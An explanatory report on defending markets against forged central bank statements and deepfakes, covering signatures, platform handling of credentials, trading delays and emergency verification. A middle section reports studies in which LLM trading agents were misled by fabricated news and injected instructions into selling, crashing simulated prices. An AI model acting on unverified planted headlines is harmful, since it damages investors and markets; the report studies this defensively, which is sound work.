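Central banks usually respond to a fake with a warning. Brunei's central bank issued a press release in July 2026 about the video that misused its name. According to Xinhua, the bank said that it had not assessed or approved the scheme, and that it never offers financial products to the public or endorses any investment. The second statement works a little like a promise to sign everything, because a saver who knows it can reject the next fake endorsement without any software. The statement doesn't help with a fake rate decision, because central banks do announce those.

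News organisations are further along. Quinn (2025), who runs the IPTC, a news industry standards body, described a scheme in which publishers sign their content and the IPTC lists the publishers it has verified. Traders mostly see official statements through news agencies, so a signed agency headline could be as useful to them as a signed statement from the central bank.

### What platforms do to the credentials

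The signature on a clip is useful on social media only if the platform keeps it or checks it and shows the result. In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight large platforms. All eight removed the credentials (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description that viewers had to click to see.

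Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran a larger audit the same month and repeated it some months later, publishing the second audit as *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

| Test | Material posted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One AI video on eight platforms | All removed the credentials; one disclosed that the video was synthetic |
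| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms | 169 labelled as AI, or 33% |
| Indicator, later audit | More than 200 AI images and videos on the same five platforms | 67% labelled on the best two platforms; 15 of 105 images on Instagram |

A central bank wants viewers to see proof that a clip is genuine, and the Indicator figures measure something slightly different. A platform can read a clip's credentials, add its own "AI" label and then discard the credentials. Platforms have done less to mark genuine clips. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) reported that YouTube introduced a "captured with a camera" label in October 2024, but that creators had to follow a careful workflow to earn it.

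Companies have been quicker to back the standard publicly than to support it in their products. Google, Meta and Microsoft all sat on C2PA's steering committee when platforms they owned failed the Post's test. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add credentials to images from its own AI tool. Four of the five platforms did label more in the second Indicator audit than in the first, and C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee. California passed a law in October 2025 requiring large platforms to show users any information that could reveal whether content was AI-generated or altered. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) still lists "most upload paths" among the things that strip credentials.

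A video can lose its credentials even without a platform. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that Sora's download button kept a video's credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

### Do people notice, and does it change their judgement?

The most closely related experiments tested other kinds of authenticity mark, and their results are discouraging. *Is Authenticity an Effective Antidote to Misinformation?*, by the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman, summarises one by Geels and colleagues (2024), which tested how badges showing verified information about a source affected the credibility of social media posts. People responded unpredictably when they had no explanation of the badges, and those who had one made serious errors of reasoning, such as trusting any message from a verified account.

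People can also place unwarranted trust in digital signatures on documents. Last, Geels and Schraffenberger (2024) found this when they had people try a prototype for signing documents with a phone-based identity wallet, and concluded that it threatens the signatures' usefulness.

The wording of a mark also affects whether people understand it. *Can blockchain-based authenticity disclosures increase consumer trust in online advertising?* reports two studies of notices telling people that a blockchain, a shared database that is hard to alter, had authenticated an advert. The notices did not make the adverts more credible. Notices that named the source without mentioning blockchain were easier to understand and improved attitudes to the advert and the brand. A label naming the central bank would probably work better than one reading "cryptographically verified".

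Labels on fakes have a mixed record. Research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, cited by the Washington Post, found that labelling content as AI-generated informed people that it was fake. Yet in August 2025 the American news host Chris Cuomo fell for a deepfake of a congresswoman that carried a prominent AI label, according to Pfefferkorn's *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*. A single case is weak evidence, but Cuomo missed the label despite having a professional reason to look.

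A forger can also exploit people who do notice credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that anyone can paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture, where it looks like a real credential until somebody clicks on it.

None of these experiments used Content Credentials or an official statement about interest rates, and none of the participants had money at stake. They show how ordinary readers treat badges and signatures, but a currency trader may well behave differently.

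### When a genuine credential is wrong

The Nikon image that kept passing an Adobe tool's check in 2026 was signed because of a flaw in the camera. Nikon introduced Content Credentials on its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks, Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which overlays pictures, would accept an existing image without credentials and sign the result as its own. He used this to make the camera sign the AI image. Nikon stopped new signatures by suspending the service in September, but did not cancel the existing ones until it revoked the certificate in November.

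Without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography, Horshack found an ordinary feature that fed the signing software something its designers had not expected. A press office could make the same mistake by letting its signing machine accept any file in a shared folder. An intruder would have far fewer ways to get a false statement signed if the machine signed only rate decisions in a fixed format, after a person had approved the exact text.

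### Should institutions sign everything?

Bart Jacobs, a Dutch computer scientist, argued in *The Authenticity Crisis* (2024) that institutions should sign their online messages systematically. Hoepman summarises the proposal and then rejects it.

Jacobs argues that people used to judge a message partly by a known face, a voice or a letterhead, and that these cues no longer work online. He wants everyone to sign their messages, and apps and browsers to check the signatures and display the result in a part of the screen that a message cannot alter. Authorities would sign as legal entities. Individuals could sign in a role, such as doctor or journalist at a particular newspaper, without giving their names. A newspaper could remove a source's signature to protect the source and add its own to vouch for the content.

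Jacobs argues that people judge truth better when they know who is speaking, though he accepts that a signed message can be false. An institution that signs everything can also disown a fake by pointing to the missing signature. He adds that this works only for institutions that people already trust to some degree.

Hoepman thinks the crisis is overblown and that signing content would be ineffective. He considers two competing explanations of why people believe false messages. One is inattention, in which people scroll quickly without stopping to think. A clear signal might then help, but working out what a signer's identity implies about a message may already be too much effort. The other is motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits their politics. They would then ignore a signature, or even distrust a message because an institution signed it.

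He also doubts that a signature has a clear meaning. It might indicate belief, endorsement or a paid promotion, and trusted sources also publish misleading things. Readers may not know who the signer is, or may confuse similar names. For example, fbi.org did not belong to the FBI in October 2025.

Some of his objections are practical. News spreads through excerpts and screenshots, which do not keep the original's signature. Social networks already use secure connections and verified accounts, so he sees little value in a signature proving that a post came from the *Wall Street Journal* when the account name already shows this. He accepts that a large institution could sign its messages, although the more often it uses a key, the harder it becomes to prevent its abuse.

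He also worries that if people learn to distrust unsigned messages, whistleblowers and others who need anonymity will lose credibility, and established bodies with the resources to sign will dominate. He sees no middle ground between signing everything and signing nothing, which is awkward for officials who post in a semi-official capacity.

*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) also raises the concern about anonymity. It describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary maker gives her name and email address when she installs editing software that supports Content Credentials. When she later wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, the software may reveal her identity.

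### Would Hoepman's objections apply to traders?

Hoepman writes about the general public, and nobody seems to have tested his objections on professional market users. The answer for them is an inference from how trading works.

Programs check every statement in the same way, so inattention is hardly a problem for them, and they have no political loyalties. The people who read headlines alongside them are less reliable. After days of heavy losses in April 2025, for example, many traders were eager to believe that Trump would pause his tariffs.

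Confusing names should not be a problem for a firm that has already stored the central bank's certificate. A central bank could also limit the risk of overusing a key by keeping one only for rate decisions. The Fed would normally use such a key eight times a year.

A signature is better evidence of truth for some statements than for others. Announcing a rate decision more or less makes it true, so Hoepman's main objection has little force there. The objection does hold for forecasts and for factual claims by ministers, such as the US energy secretary's false post about the tanker escort.

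His argument that account names already identify the source fails when an account is hijacked, as the SEC's was. If the SEC had routinely signed its posts, traders could have noticed that the fake one had no signature.

A signing scheme could also protect a market even if only some traders used it. In the simplified version of Dutta's model, where each price move leads to 0.87 more, 100 moves caused directly by a fake would grow to about 770. If signature checks stopped 60 of the first 100, the total would fall to about 310, even if those trading on the price alone checked nothing. This assumes that later trading shrinks in proportion, which may not hold in a thin market. Misinformation on social media is harder to contain this way, because readers can believe and repeat a false claim with no price to reflect other people's doubts.

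For traders, a serious objection remains that copies lose their signatures. A signature on the Fed's statement does not cover a news agency's headline about it, and many programs trade on headlines. The agency would have to check the statement and sign its own headline, as Jacobs suggests for newspapers. Signed headlines would have exposed an outsider imitating Bloomberg, but not Bloomberg's own headlines about Vinci, which its journalists wrote in good faith from a forged release.

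Hoepman is probably right about savers and depositors. Someone who sees a fake clip of a governor admitting that a bank has failed will not run verification software, and may open the bank's app before any label appears. Signing rate decisions for trading firms would not prevent that.

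## Would a delay before publishing or trading help?

A trader can check a signed rate decision almost at once, but she needs more time to check an unsigned clip or a startling headline. A holding period gives her that time but makes her slower to act. A newsroom can wait before publishing, a trading firm can wait before sending an order, and an exchange can halt trading for everyone.

### Callbacks and second sources in newsrooms

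Calling the authority before publishing delays a story by a few minutes. Vinci's spokesman denied the forged release by telephone four minutes after Bloomberg's first headline, so a reporter who had called him first would have learned it was fake before publishing. The reporter has to use a number the newsroom already holds, because a forged release may list the forgers' own mobile number, as the Vinci release did. A newsroom also shouldn't accept an incoming call as confirmation, since the caller could be using a cloned voice.

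A newsroom can also require a second source, but this helps only if that source has checked independently. Suppose two outlets each let through one false report in 20. If they check separately, only one in 400 gets past both. If the second copies the first, the figure is still one in 20. Reuters relied on another outlet in this way when it published the false tariff headline of April 2025. Its withdrawal notice named a CNBC headline as the source, according to TheWrap's *Reuters Retracts Bogus Report That Trump Was Considering Tariffs Pause* (2025).

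News agencies compete on speed, so one that waits four minutes while a rival publishes will lose customers. Trading firms face similar pressure, and some now let AI programs decide how to act on a headline.

### AI programs that trade on false headlines

After hackers posted the false White House tweet in 2013, the first high-speed trading firms took about 15 seconds to react, according to Nanex, quoted in Fortune that week. One blogger estimated two minutes from his charts, but even 15 seconds is slow for a trading program. Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, concluded that people probably made the first trades and that programs then followed the falling price.

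People may matter less in the next hoax because large language models can now read a headline and place an order themselves. The US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI trading agents by September 2026. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested how easily false information misleads such an agent. They built a simple trading program on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and gave it real price data for 15 US stocks. They added fabricated text to its news feed and counted how often its decision to buy, sell or hold changed.

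Fabricated information changed the program's decision in 62% of tests, and invented breaking news changed it in 79%. Text that tried to give the program new instructions, the usual way of attacking a language model, worked in only 14%. Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance director's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision for every stock every time. A false surprise in economic data, the closest test to a fake central bank announcement, worked about half the time.

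The program responded to signs of credibility. Removing the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to zero, although the claim was the same. Adding "unconfirmed reports suggest" reduced the success rate by 60% to 80%. A forged announcement from a central bank governor would include a source and urgent wording, but so would a genuine emergency announcement, so a program can't tell them apart by reading the text more carefully.

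More capable models were only somewhat better at resisting these attacks. GPT-5, which is more than a year old, changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the strongest attacks. Attacks sometimes failed only because the researchers had labelled the false item as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item but acted on 46% of the same items when they appeared as ordinary headlines. *TradeTrap* (2025) also tested trading agents with coordinated fake news in replays of past markets. One agent's return relative to its worst loss fell by about 70%. Another agent, which followed a more rigid procedure, kept its returns fairly stable, but the false stories still influenced its decisions.

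In a separate experiment, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three newer models 300 shares each and replayed real hoaxes from the past. DeepSeek's and Google's models sold on nearly every showing of the 2013 White House tweet. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about that tweet and a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and in 307 of those replies it asked for confirmation.

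In 2000, a forged press release cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes. When given that release, all three models sold everything. Even the cautious model, which required confirmation of an explosion, acted on a statement that appeared to come from the company itself. A fake central bank statement would have the same advantage of appearing to come from the institution it concerns.

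Famous hoaxes are also a poor test, because accounts of them are in the models' training data. Google's model sold in 28% of decisions when the 2013 tweet named Barack Obama, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the item a hoax. With "the President" in place of his name, the model sold in 96%.

Some of these programs already take long enough to decide that they could check a source without adding any delay. One popular design, in which several AI "analysts" confer before trading, took about four minutes per decision, as long as it took to get a denial from Vinci's spokesman, but it spends that time analysing the news. None of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed checks both where a report came from and whether a second source confirms it.

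### When does waiting pay?

Suppose a trader sees a headline that she could trade on at once. She gains g if it is true and loses l if it is false, and the chance that it is false is q. If she waits for confirmation she never trades on a fake, but faster rivals take a share f of the gain when the news is true. Her expected results are

trading at once = (1 − q) × g − q × l

waiting = (1 − q) × (1 − f) × g

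Waiting is better when

q / (1 − q) > f × g / l

Suppose the gain is 0.5%, the loss is 1%, and rivals capture 80% of the gain. The right-hand side is then 0.8 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.4, so waiting is better only if q is above 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%. The table shows the trader's average result on a $1 million position.

| Chance the headline is false | She trades at once | She waits, rivals do not | Everyone has to wait |
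|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,500 | $900 | $4,500 |
| 20% | $2,000 | $800 | $4,000 |
| 30% | $500 | $700 | $3,500 |
| 40% | −$1,000 | $600 | $3,000 |

A sensible trader could therefore act on a headline she thinks has a one-in-five chance of being fake. If her rivals reason the same way, they will all trade on it, and the price will move as if they believed it.

If everyone has to wait, nobody takes the gain first, so f is zero and waiting is the better choice whenever there is any chance of a fake. Every trader does better in the last column than in the first, but no trader can achieve that result alone. A voluntary agreement would be fragile, because a lone trader who broke it could buy at the old price before anyone else. If that raised her gain from 0.5% to 0.75%, then with a 10% chance of a fake she would expect $5,750 from cheating and $4,500 from waiting. As more traders cheated, those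 who still waited would lose more of their gain and soon stop waiting.

Firms that are not especially fast have less reason to trade before checking a statement, because Chordia and colleagues' estimates suggest they give up little profit on scheduled figures by waiting. Trading quickly on surprise news is probably worth more, because prices move further.

The model assumes that waiting always exposes a fake. If waiting exposes only a share c of fakes, the right-hand side becomes f × g / (c × l). If it exposes one fake in four, the trader in the example should wait only when q exceeds 62%.

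### How exchanges make everyone wait

An exchange can impose a delay that no trader would choose alone. US exchanges already delay trading in several ways, although they designed those rules for sharp price moves and company news, not for forged statements.

Exchanges can halt trading in one company's shares to give the market time to digest important news, according to *Guardrails for Market Volatility* from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. Between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m., companies listed on Nasdaq must tell the exchange about certain kinds of major news at least ten minutes before announcing it, according to Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Issues New FAQ On MarketWatch News Submittals* (2024). Before halting the shares, Nasdaq staff confirm the news with a company source, which is a form of callback, under a procedure described in the Federal Register (2007). A forged company announcement would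 normally reach the public without this advance notice, and the missing notice could itself alert the staff. Central banks have no similar duty to warn an exchange, and their decisions affect many markets at once.

Other rules respond only to prices. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the price bands for US shares, known as Limit Up-Limit Down. The centre of the band is the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's stock with an average price of $25, the band is 5% either way, from $23.75 to $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best bid to buy rises to the top, and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

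Overnight trading will have looser protection. Exchanges expect to introduce 20% price bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. from 6 December 2026, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Trading will not pause automatically when a stock hits a band, but the exchange that lists the stock can halt trading in it for the rest of the night.

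The thresholds for market-wide circuit breakers come from FX News Group's *Nasdaq issues reminder on market wide circuit breakers*, and those for futures come from *limit up limit down*, a summary by the broker StoneX.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band, large US companies | 5% from the five-minute average, for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause |
| Price band, most smaller companies | 10%, or 20% for shares from $0.75 to $3 | Five-minute pause |
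| Overnight price band | 20% from evening reference prices | No trades beyond the band |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | S&P 500 down 20% | Halt for the rest of the day |
| US share index futures | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | Trading continues, but not below the limit |
| US crude oil futures | 10% either way | Two-minute halt |

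Most false statements would not trigger these rules. The 2013 tweet lowered the Dow by about 1%. The false tariff headline sent shares up, and the market-wide breakers respond only to falls. Gómez-Cram and Grotteria found that a genuine Fed statement moves US shares by 0.36% on average, so a fake would have to push them down nearly 20 times as far to stop the whole market.

A steady fall can also stay within the price bands. If a share loses 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the current price, or slightly more between updates, so the price never falls 5% below the average. The share could lose a tenth of its value in ten minutes without triggering a trading pause.

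A speed bump briefly delays every order sent to an exchange. The US exchange IEX, for example, delays orders by 350 microseconds, mainly so that it can update its prices before the fastest traders exploit old ones. A speed bump gives traders no extra time to check whether a statement is genuine, because the delay begins after they send their orders.

In an interval auction, an exchange collects orders for a fixed time and then fills them together at a single price. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim have proposed holding one every tenth of a second. A trader who spent 50 milliseconds checking a digital signature could make the same auction as a rival who did not check, so f would be zero for any check that fits inside the interval. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every five seconds until 2020, which would have been long enough for a program to check an official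 website but not for a reporter to make a phone call.

### Do halts calm a market?

The best case for halts comes from the price bands' trial period. Studies by the exchanges and by SEC economists found that the bands dampened price swings, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The exchanges run the bands and wrote that part of the notice, so they are not neutral, but the SEC reached a similar conclusion before making the bands permanent in 2019.

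In 2025, prices reached the edge of a band about 97,000 times, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee, and 10,763 of those episodes led to a pause. In the rest, about eight out of nine, somebody traded at the limit price or withdrew the quote within 15 seconds. The largest companies, roughly a thousand stocks, together had only about one pause every two or three trading days. These figures don't show what prices would have done without the rule.

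Halts can also bring selling forward. Traders who expect the market to close soon may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their sales push prices closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, a new rule in China paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main share index and closed the market after a 7% fall. On the 4th and the 7th, the fall reached 7% within minutes of reopening, and regulators then suspended the rule. This is consistent with a rush to sell, though the market might have fallen anyway. The US circuit breakers have wider gaps between thresholds, which leaves more room for trading to settle after the first halt.

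The evidence on markets full of AI programs comes from a simulation. After measuring how the three models reacted to false news, Wang and Saxena let up to 800 copies trade a single stock priced at $100. Each copy held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. With 400 copies, one false headline about an SEC investigation lowered the price by about 9.6% on average. They then tested several kinds of delay.

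| Rule, with 400 programs | Average largest fall after the false headline |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| Programs stop trading after losing 3% | 3.6% |
| Ten-minute freeze on the programs' orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% |
| No trade on a headline without a second source | 0.1% |

The US price bands caused no pauses in 300 runs with 200 or 400 programs, because the orders arrived over four minutes and the five-minute average fell along with the price. The freeze worked because it reacted to a much smaller fall. But it also stopped programs when nothing was wrong, up to 2.4 times in a quiet hour for those using Google's model.

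Requiring a second source worked best, but only if nearly all the programs followed the rule. When half of the 400 acted without confirmation, their selling was enough to overwhelm the buyers, and the price crashed (fell at least 5%) in 88% of runs. This qualifies the earlier estimate, based on Dutta's figures, that partial checking reduces the damage in proportion. In a thin market, checking may do little until so few programs sell without it that the buyers can absorb their sales.

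The simulation probably overstates how well a freeze would work. Its other traders always knew that the share was worth $100 and bought whenever it was cheaper, but real traders do not know what a share is worth during a hoax. The simulated market was also tiny compared with the markets that react most to central banks, as its 400 programs held only about $12 million of shares between them.

### How long would the delay have to be?

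A delay that relies on a denial has to last until the denial is issued. The next table compares the delays with the correction times in the earlier cases, measured from when the false statement appeared.

| Delay | Length | Corrections it would have outlasted |
|---|---|---|
| Speed bump | 350 microseconds | None |
| Proposed interval auction | 0.1 seconds | None |
| Wait at the edge of a price band | 15 seconds | None |
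| Crude oil futures halt | 2 minutes | None |
| Single-stock pause | 5 minutes | The Vinci spokesman's telephone denial, and possibly the Associated Press's |
| Freeze in the simulation | 10 minutes | Also Bloomberg's Vinci corrections, and possibly the deletion of the tanker post |
| Market-wide halt | 15 minutes | Also, just about, the SEC's first warning in January 2024 |

A halt would end somewhat later than this, because it starts only after prices have moved. Even so, none of these delays would have lasted until the SEC corrected the post on its hijacked account, 31 minutes after the intruder published it. US share-trading rules also would not have stopped trading in bitcoin itself.

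A trader who looks for the original statement needs a much shorter delay. A program could have searched the SEC's website within seconds of the false post, and a person could have watched the relevant part of the tariff interview in a minute or two. A delay of a few seconds therefore helps if the authority has a reliable official channel or signs its statements, but it does little if only a press officer's denial can expose the fake.

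### What a delay does to true news

Most official statements are genuine, so a delay usually holds up accurate information. While trading is paused, nobody can sell or otherwise protect themselves against bad news, and the price stays wrong for longer. The exchanges conceded in the SEC notice that overnight bands may prevent prices from fully reflecting news. They argued that the bands would materially affect only a minority of stocks, and chose to end them at 4 a.m. because companies often announce results before the market opens.

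A delay may do less harm if programs overreact to true news too. Wang and Saxena also simulated a genuine 8% fall in the share's value. Without controls, the 400 programs pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and their owners ended roughly 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held on. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. This supports a pause for people who let a program manage their shares, but it is much weaker evidence that a pause would suit a bank that urgently needs to sell.

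A halt can also hamper a forger who has bet on a falling price. He profits by buying at the bottom, before the denial arrives. If trading stays closed until the denial, he has to buy after the price has recovered.

But a halt in one market does not stop traders who have access to another. When an exchange halts trading in a share, a large fund may still be able to trade futures, a foreign listing or a private contract with a bank, while someone with an ordinary brokerage account has to wait. The fund then takes the gain that the halt was supposed to preserve for everyone, so f rises again for those who have to wait.

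A trading delay is hardest to enforce in the markets where an impersonated central banker would matter most. Currencies trade around the clock through banks and electronic platforms in many countries, and no single exchange can halt all of that trading. Government bonds also trade largely between dealers. A regulator could halt bond futures for 15 minutes while it waited for a central bank's denial, but dealers could keep trading the underlying bonds.

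## How could an unscheduled emergency statement be verified?

An emergency statement is the hardest kind to verify because a real one can show the usual signs of a forgery. It comes when no meeting is scheduled, it may not resemble any earlier statement, and the official may be speaking from home over a poor line. Traders also expect surprises in a crisis, and Bateman thought public fakes would be most powerful when they amplified bad news already circulating. Waiting also does more harm than usual, because a fund that needs help may have to sell assets while others are still confirming that help is coming.

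Officials also do much of their crisis work by telephone. The Federal Reserve's *Chair Powell's calendar* (2020) lists nine phone calls that began before 2:00 p.m. on 2 March 2020, the day before the Fed's first emergency rate cut of the pandemic. Four of them began at 1:00 p.m. or later. The nine included calls with the governor of China's central bank and the US Treasury secretary, and two lasted only three minutes. A brief call in a cloned voice would not have seemed odd that day.

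### Two genuine emergencies

On Sunday 15 March 2020 the Fed's rate-setters met by video at 10:00 a.m. According to the Fed's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020*, Powell told them that the announcement and all the documents would go out at 5:00 p.m., with a press conference at 6:00. The committee cut its rate by a full percentage point, to near zero, and promised to buy at least $700 billion of bonds. The Fed published the decision on its website. Powell then answered questions on a conference call, so reporters had only his voice to identify him by.

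The Fed issued two other unscheduled statements that month, at 10:00 a.m. on Tuesday 3 March and 8:00 a.m. on Monday 23 March. The time and day of release therefore could not show whether a statement was genuine, but all three appeared on the same website.

A forged announcement of a full-point rate cut would have been easy to believe that Sunday, because futures prices already implied a cut of that size at the meeting due that week. Officials also worried that the real announcement would frighten people. Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, warned that aggressive action could lead some to wonder what the Fed knew that they did not. A fake rescue could cause alarm for the same reason.

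The Fed would have had plenty of time to sign its Sunday emergency decision. The committee voted on a draft that staff had sent out the day before, adding only the words "at least" in two places, and Powell wanted to finish by early afternoon. US share futures did not reopen until 6:00 p.m., which gave traders in them an hour to check the news. Anyone who doubted it could also check other central banks' statements. investingLive's *Post Federal Open Market Committee meeting press conference underway right now* (2020) linked to statements by the European Central Bank and the Bank of England about the same coordinated action.

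The Bank of England had less time in September 2022. The government's tax and borrowing plans had set off a steep fall in the price of UK government bonds (gilts). Many pension schemes held gilts through funds that had borrowed to buy them, and as prices fell those funds had to find cash or sell. Cunliffe (2022), a deputy governor, wrote to Parliament that the yield on 30-year gilts rose by 67 basis points between the morning and evening of 27 September. That rise cuts the price of a 30-year bond by roughly a tenth. Several funds would probably have had to start winding up the next morning.

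Bank of England staff designed a rescue overnight, and in the late morning of 28 September the Bank announced that it would start buying long-dated gilts that day. Cunliffe does not give the exact minute. The Bank published the announcement on its website as a press notice, alongside its *Gilt Market Operations* (2022), which described the purchases. *BOE Delays Gilt Sales, Acts To Steady Longer End*, a newswire report by Commons stamped 10:35 with no time zone, put the 30-year yield at 4.45%, down from 5.05% earlier. By the end of the day, the yield had fallen by more than 100 basis points.

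Much of the announcement's effect came from investors believing it. The Bank bought only £3.7 billion of gilts in its first six auctions, although it had been ready to buy up to £5 billion a day, and Cunliffe attributed the low total partly to the credibility of the promise. A convincing fake could therefore have had a similar effect for a while, and doubts about the real promise would have weakened its effect.

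Traders could confirm the news in two ways besides checking the Bank of England's website. The Treasury, which had agreed to cover any losses, issued its own press release the same day, *HMT response to Bank of England financial stability intervention* (2022). Dealers could also offer gilts at that day's auction and see whether the Bank bought them. A five-minute check would probably have cost the funds little, but if traders had still doubted the news that afternoon, the forced sales that the Bank was trying to prevent might have begun.

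Traders who had confirmed the source could still misunderstand the purpose of the purchases. *Thirteen days in October*, a speech by the Bank's head of markets (Hauser, 2022), suggested that some traders at first thought the Bank was restarting quantitative easing, its programme of buying bonds to stimulate the economy. The purchases were temporary and had a different purpose.

### The three safeguards compared

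The table assumes that readers make the check and that the authority has kept its promise to publish and sign every decision.

| Problem | Official release channel | Digital signature | Holding period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Stops a false decision, which is missing from the site | Stops a false decision, which has no valid signature | Limits the damage if a denial comes in time |
| Account takeover | Limits it: exposes a false social media post, but not a false page on the official site | Stops it, unless the intruder also has the key | Limits it: the authority has time to regain control |
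| Misquotation | Limits it: readers can find the original | Limits it: readers can prove the original wording | Limits it: readers have time to look |
| Official's own mistake | Misses it | Misses it, and may add to confidence in the error | Limits it: the authority has time to correct it |
| Theft of the signing key | Limits it: the false statement is missing from the site | Misses it until the authority revokes the certificate | Limits it: the authority has time to notice |

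The table does not cover fake recordings of private conversations, because nobody would expect a real one to be posted on a website or signed.

Signing and a release channel work best together, since a thief who steals the key still has to get into the website. If the bank has a 1% chance each year of losing the key and a 2% chance of losing control of the website, and the two are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 5,000. But one intruder inside the bank's network might get both. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends asking whether several pieces of evidence share assumptions and ways of failing. Here, keeping the signing machine off the network that runs the website would remove one shared way of failing.

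Requiring both checks also means that a genuine emergency statement can fail verification in two ways. The OBR's site crashed under heavy traffic within minutes of its leak. A bank can reduce the risk from such a crash by posting copies of the signed statement on several sites named in advance, such as the finance ministry's, because the signature is valid wherever the file is hosted.

### An invented emergency at 3 a.m.

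This example is invented, and its times and price moves are guesses based on the earlier cases. A European country's currency has been falling for a week, and people wonder whether the authorities will impose capital controls, which are limits on moving money abroad. At 3:00 a.m. on a winter Wednesday, when it is 11:00 a.m. in Tokyo, somebody posts a 40-second clip of the central bank governor's cloned voice. Sounding tired and speaking over a crackling line, the voice announces that from 6:00 a.m. nobody may send more than $1,000 a month out of the country.

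With present practice, the night might go like this.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3:00 | The recording appears on X and in a traders' chat group |
| 3:01 | An account with 800,000 followers turns it into a headline |
| 3:02 | Traders and programs sell, and the currency falls 2% |
| 3:04 | A newsroom in Singapore takes the fall as support for the story and publishes it |
| 3:05 | A reporter calls the bank's press office and gets a recorded message; the bank's website shows nothing |
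| 3:12 | Detection software rates the recording "probably synthetic"; the currency is down 6% |
| 3:20 | A reporter wakes a press officer, who cannot deny the story because nobody would have told her about a secret plan |
| 3:40 | She reaches the governor, who says the recording is fake |
| 3:50 | The bank posts a denial on X, and some readers suspect that a hacker wrote it |
| 4:05 | The denial appears on the website, and the currency recovers to 2% below its starting point |
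| 7:00 | People who heard the recording but not the denial queue at cash machines |

The absence of an announcement on the bank's website at 3:05 was little help, because the bank had never said that emergency measures would appear there first. The bank's denial was also weaker evidence than usual, because a government that plans capital controls has good reason to deny them until they take effect. A warning would prompt people to move their money out.

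Suppose the bank has already promised to post every emergency measure, signed, on one page of its website before any official announces it elsewhere. News agencies and trading firms have stored its certificate. Three duty officers have signing devices at home, and any two of them can sign. Every minute, a separate machine posts a notice with the current time and the number of the latest decision, signed with a key that can sign only these notices. Certificate authorities similarly reissue their lists of revoked certificates on a schedule so that readers can tell whether a list is current.

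| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3:00 | The recording appears; the bank's latest notice still gives decision 14, from three weeks earlier, as the most recent |
| 3:01 | Programs that require a signature ignore the headline, but some people sell and the currency falls 1% |
| 3:02 | The Singapore newsroom holds the unsigned recording and calls the bank's duty line on a number it already had |
| 3:04 | A duty officer checks the bank's record of decisions and finds nothing new |
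| 3:07 | Two officers sign a denial, and the bank posts it |
| 3:08 | News agencies check the signature and publish the denial; data terminals show it beside headlines about the recording |
| 3:15 | The currency has recovered most of its fall |
| 3:40 | The governor confirms that he never made the recording, and the bank signs a fuller denial |

Much of the time saved comes from the wording of the denial. The duty officers say only that the bank has issued no such decision, which they can confirm from its records. They leave open whether the voice is fake until the governor wakes up.

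The promise to sign statements also gives a trader good reason to doubt the recording before any denial arrives, because a genuine emergency measure would almost certainly have come with a signature. Her decision not to sell protects the currency only if enough other traders also hold off.

The same protocol could do harm if the controls were real but two of the three devices failed. Programs and newsrooms would reject a genuine announcement, and banks might open without the controls in place. The bank therefore needs a fallback, such as a notice signed by the finance ministry with its own key, and must announce that fallback in advance. Otherwise a forger could explain a missing signature by claiming that the signing system was down.

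### What a denial can achieve

Central banks already deny fakes on their websites. The Central Bank of Malta posted its warning about deepfakes of governors at 5:30 p.m. on 13 August 2026. Banco de la República (2026), Colombia's central bank, posted one at 11:20 a.m. on 23 April about an AI-made interview with its governor on a television news set. These denials suit slow-moving scams, but a reader who receives a screenshot of one cannot tell whether it is real, and a forger could fake a denial, as the Vinci hoaxers did. Signing the denial protects against forgery, and including a time and serial number stops anyone from reusing it against a later, genuine statement.

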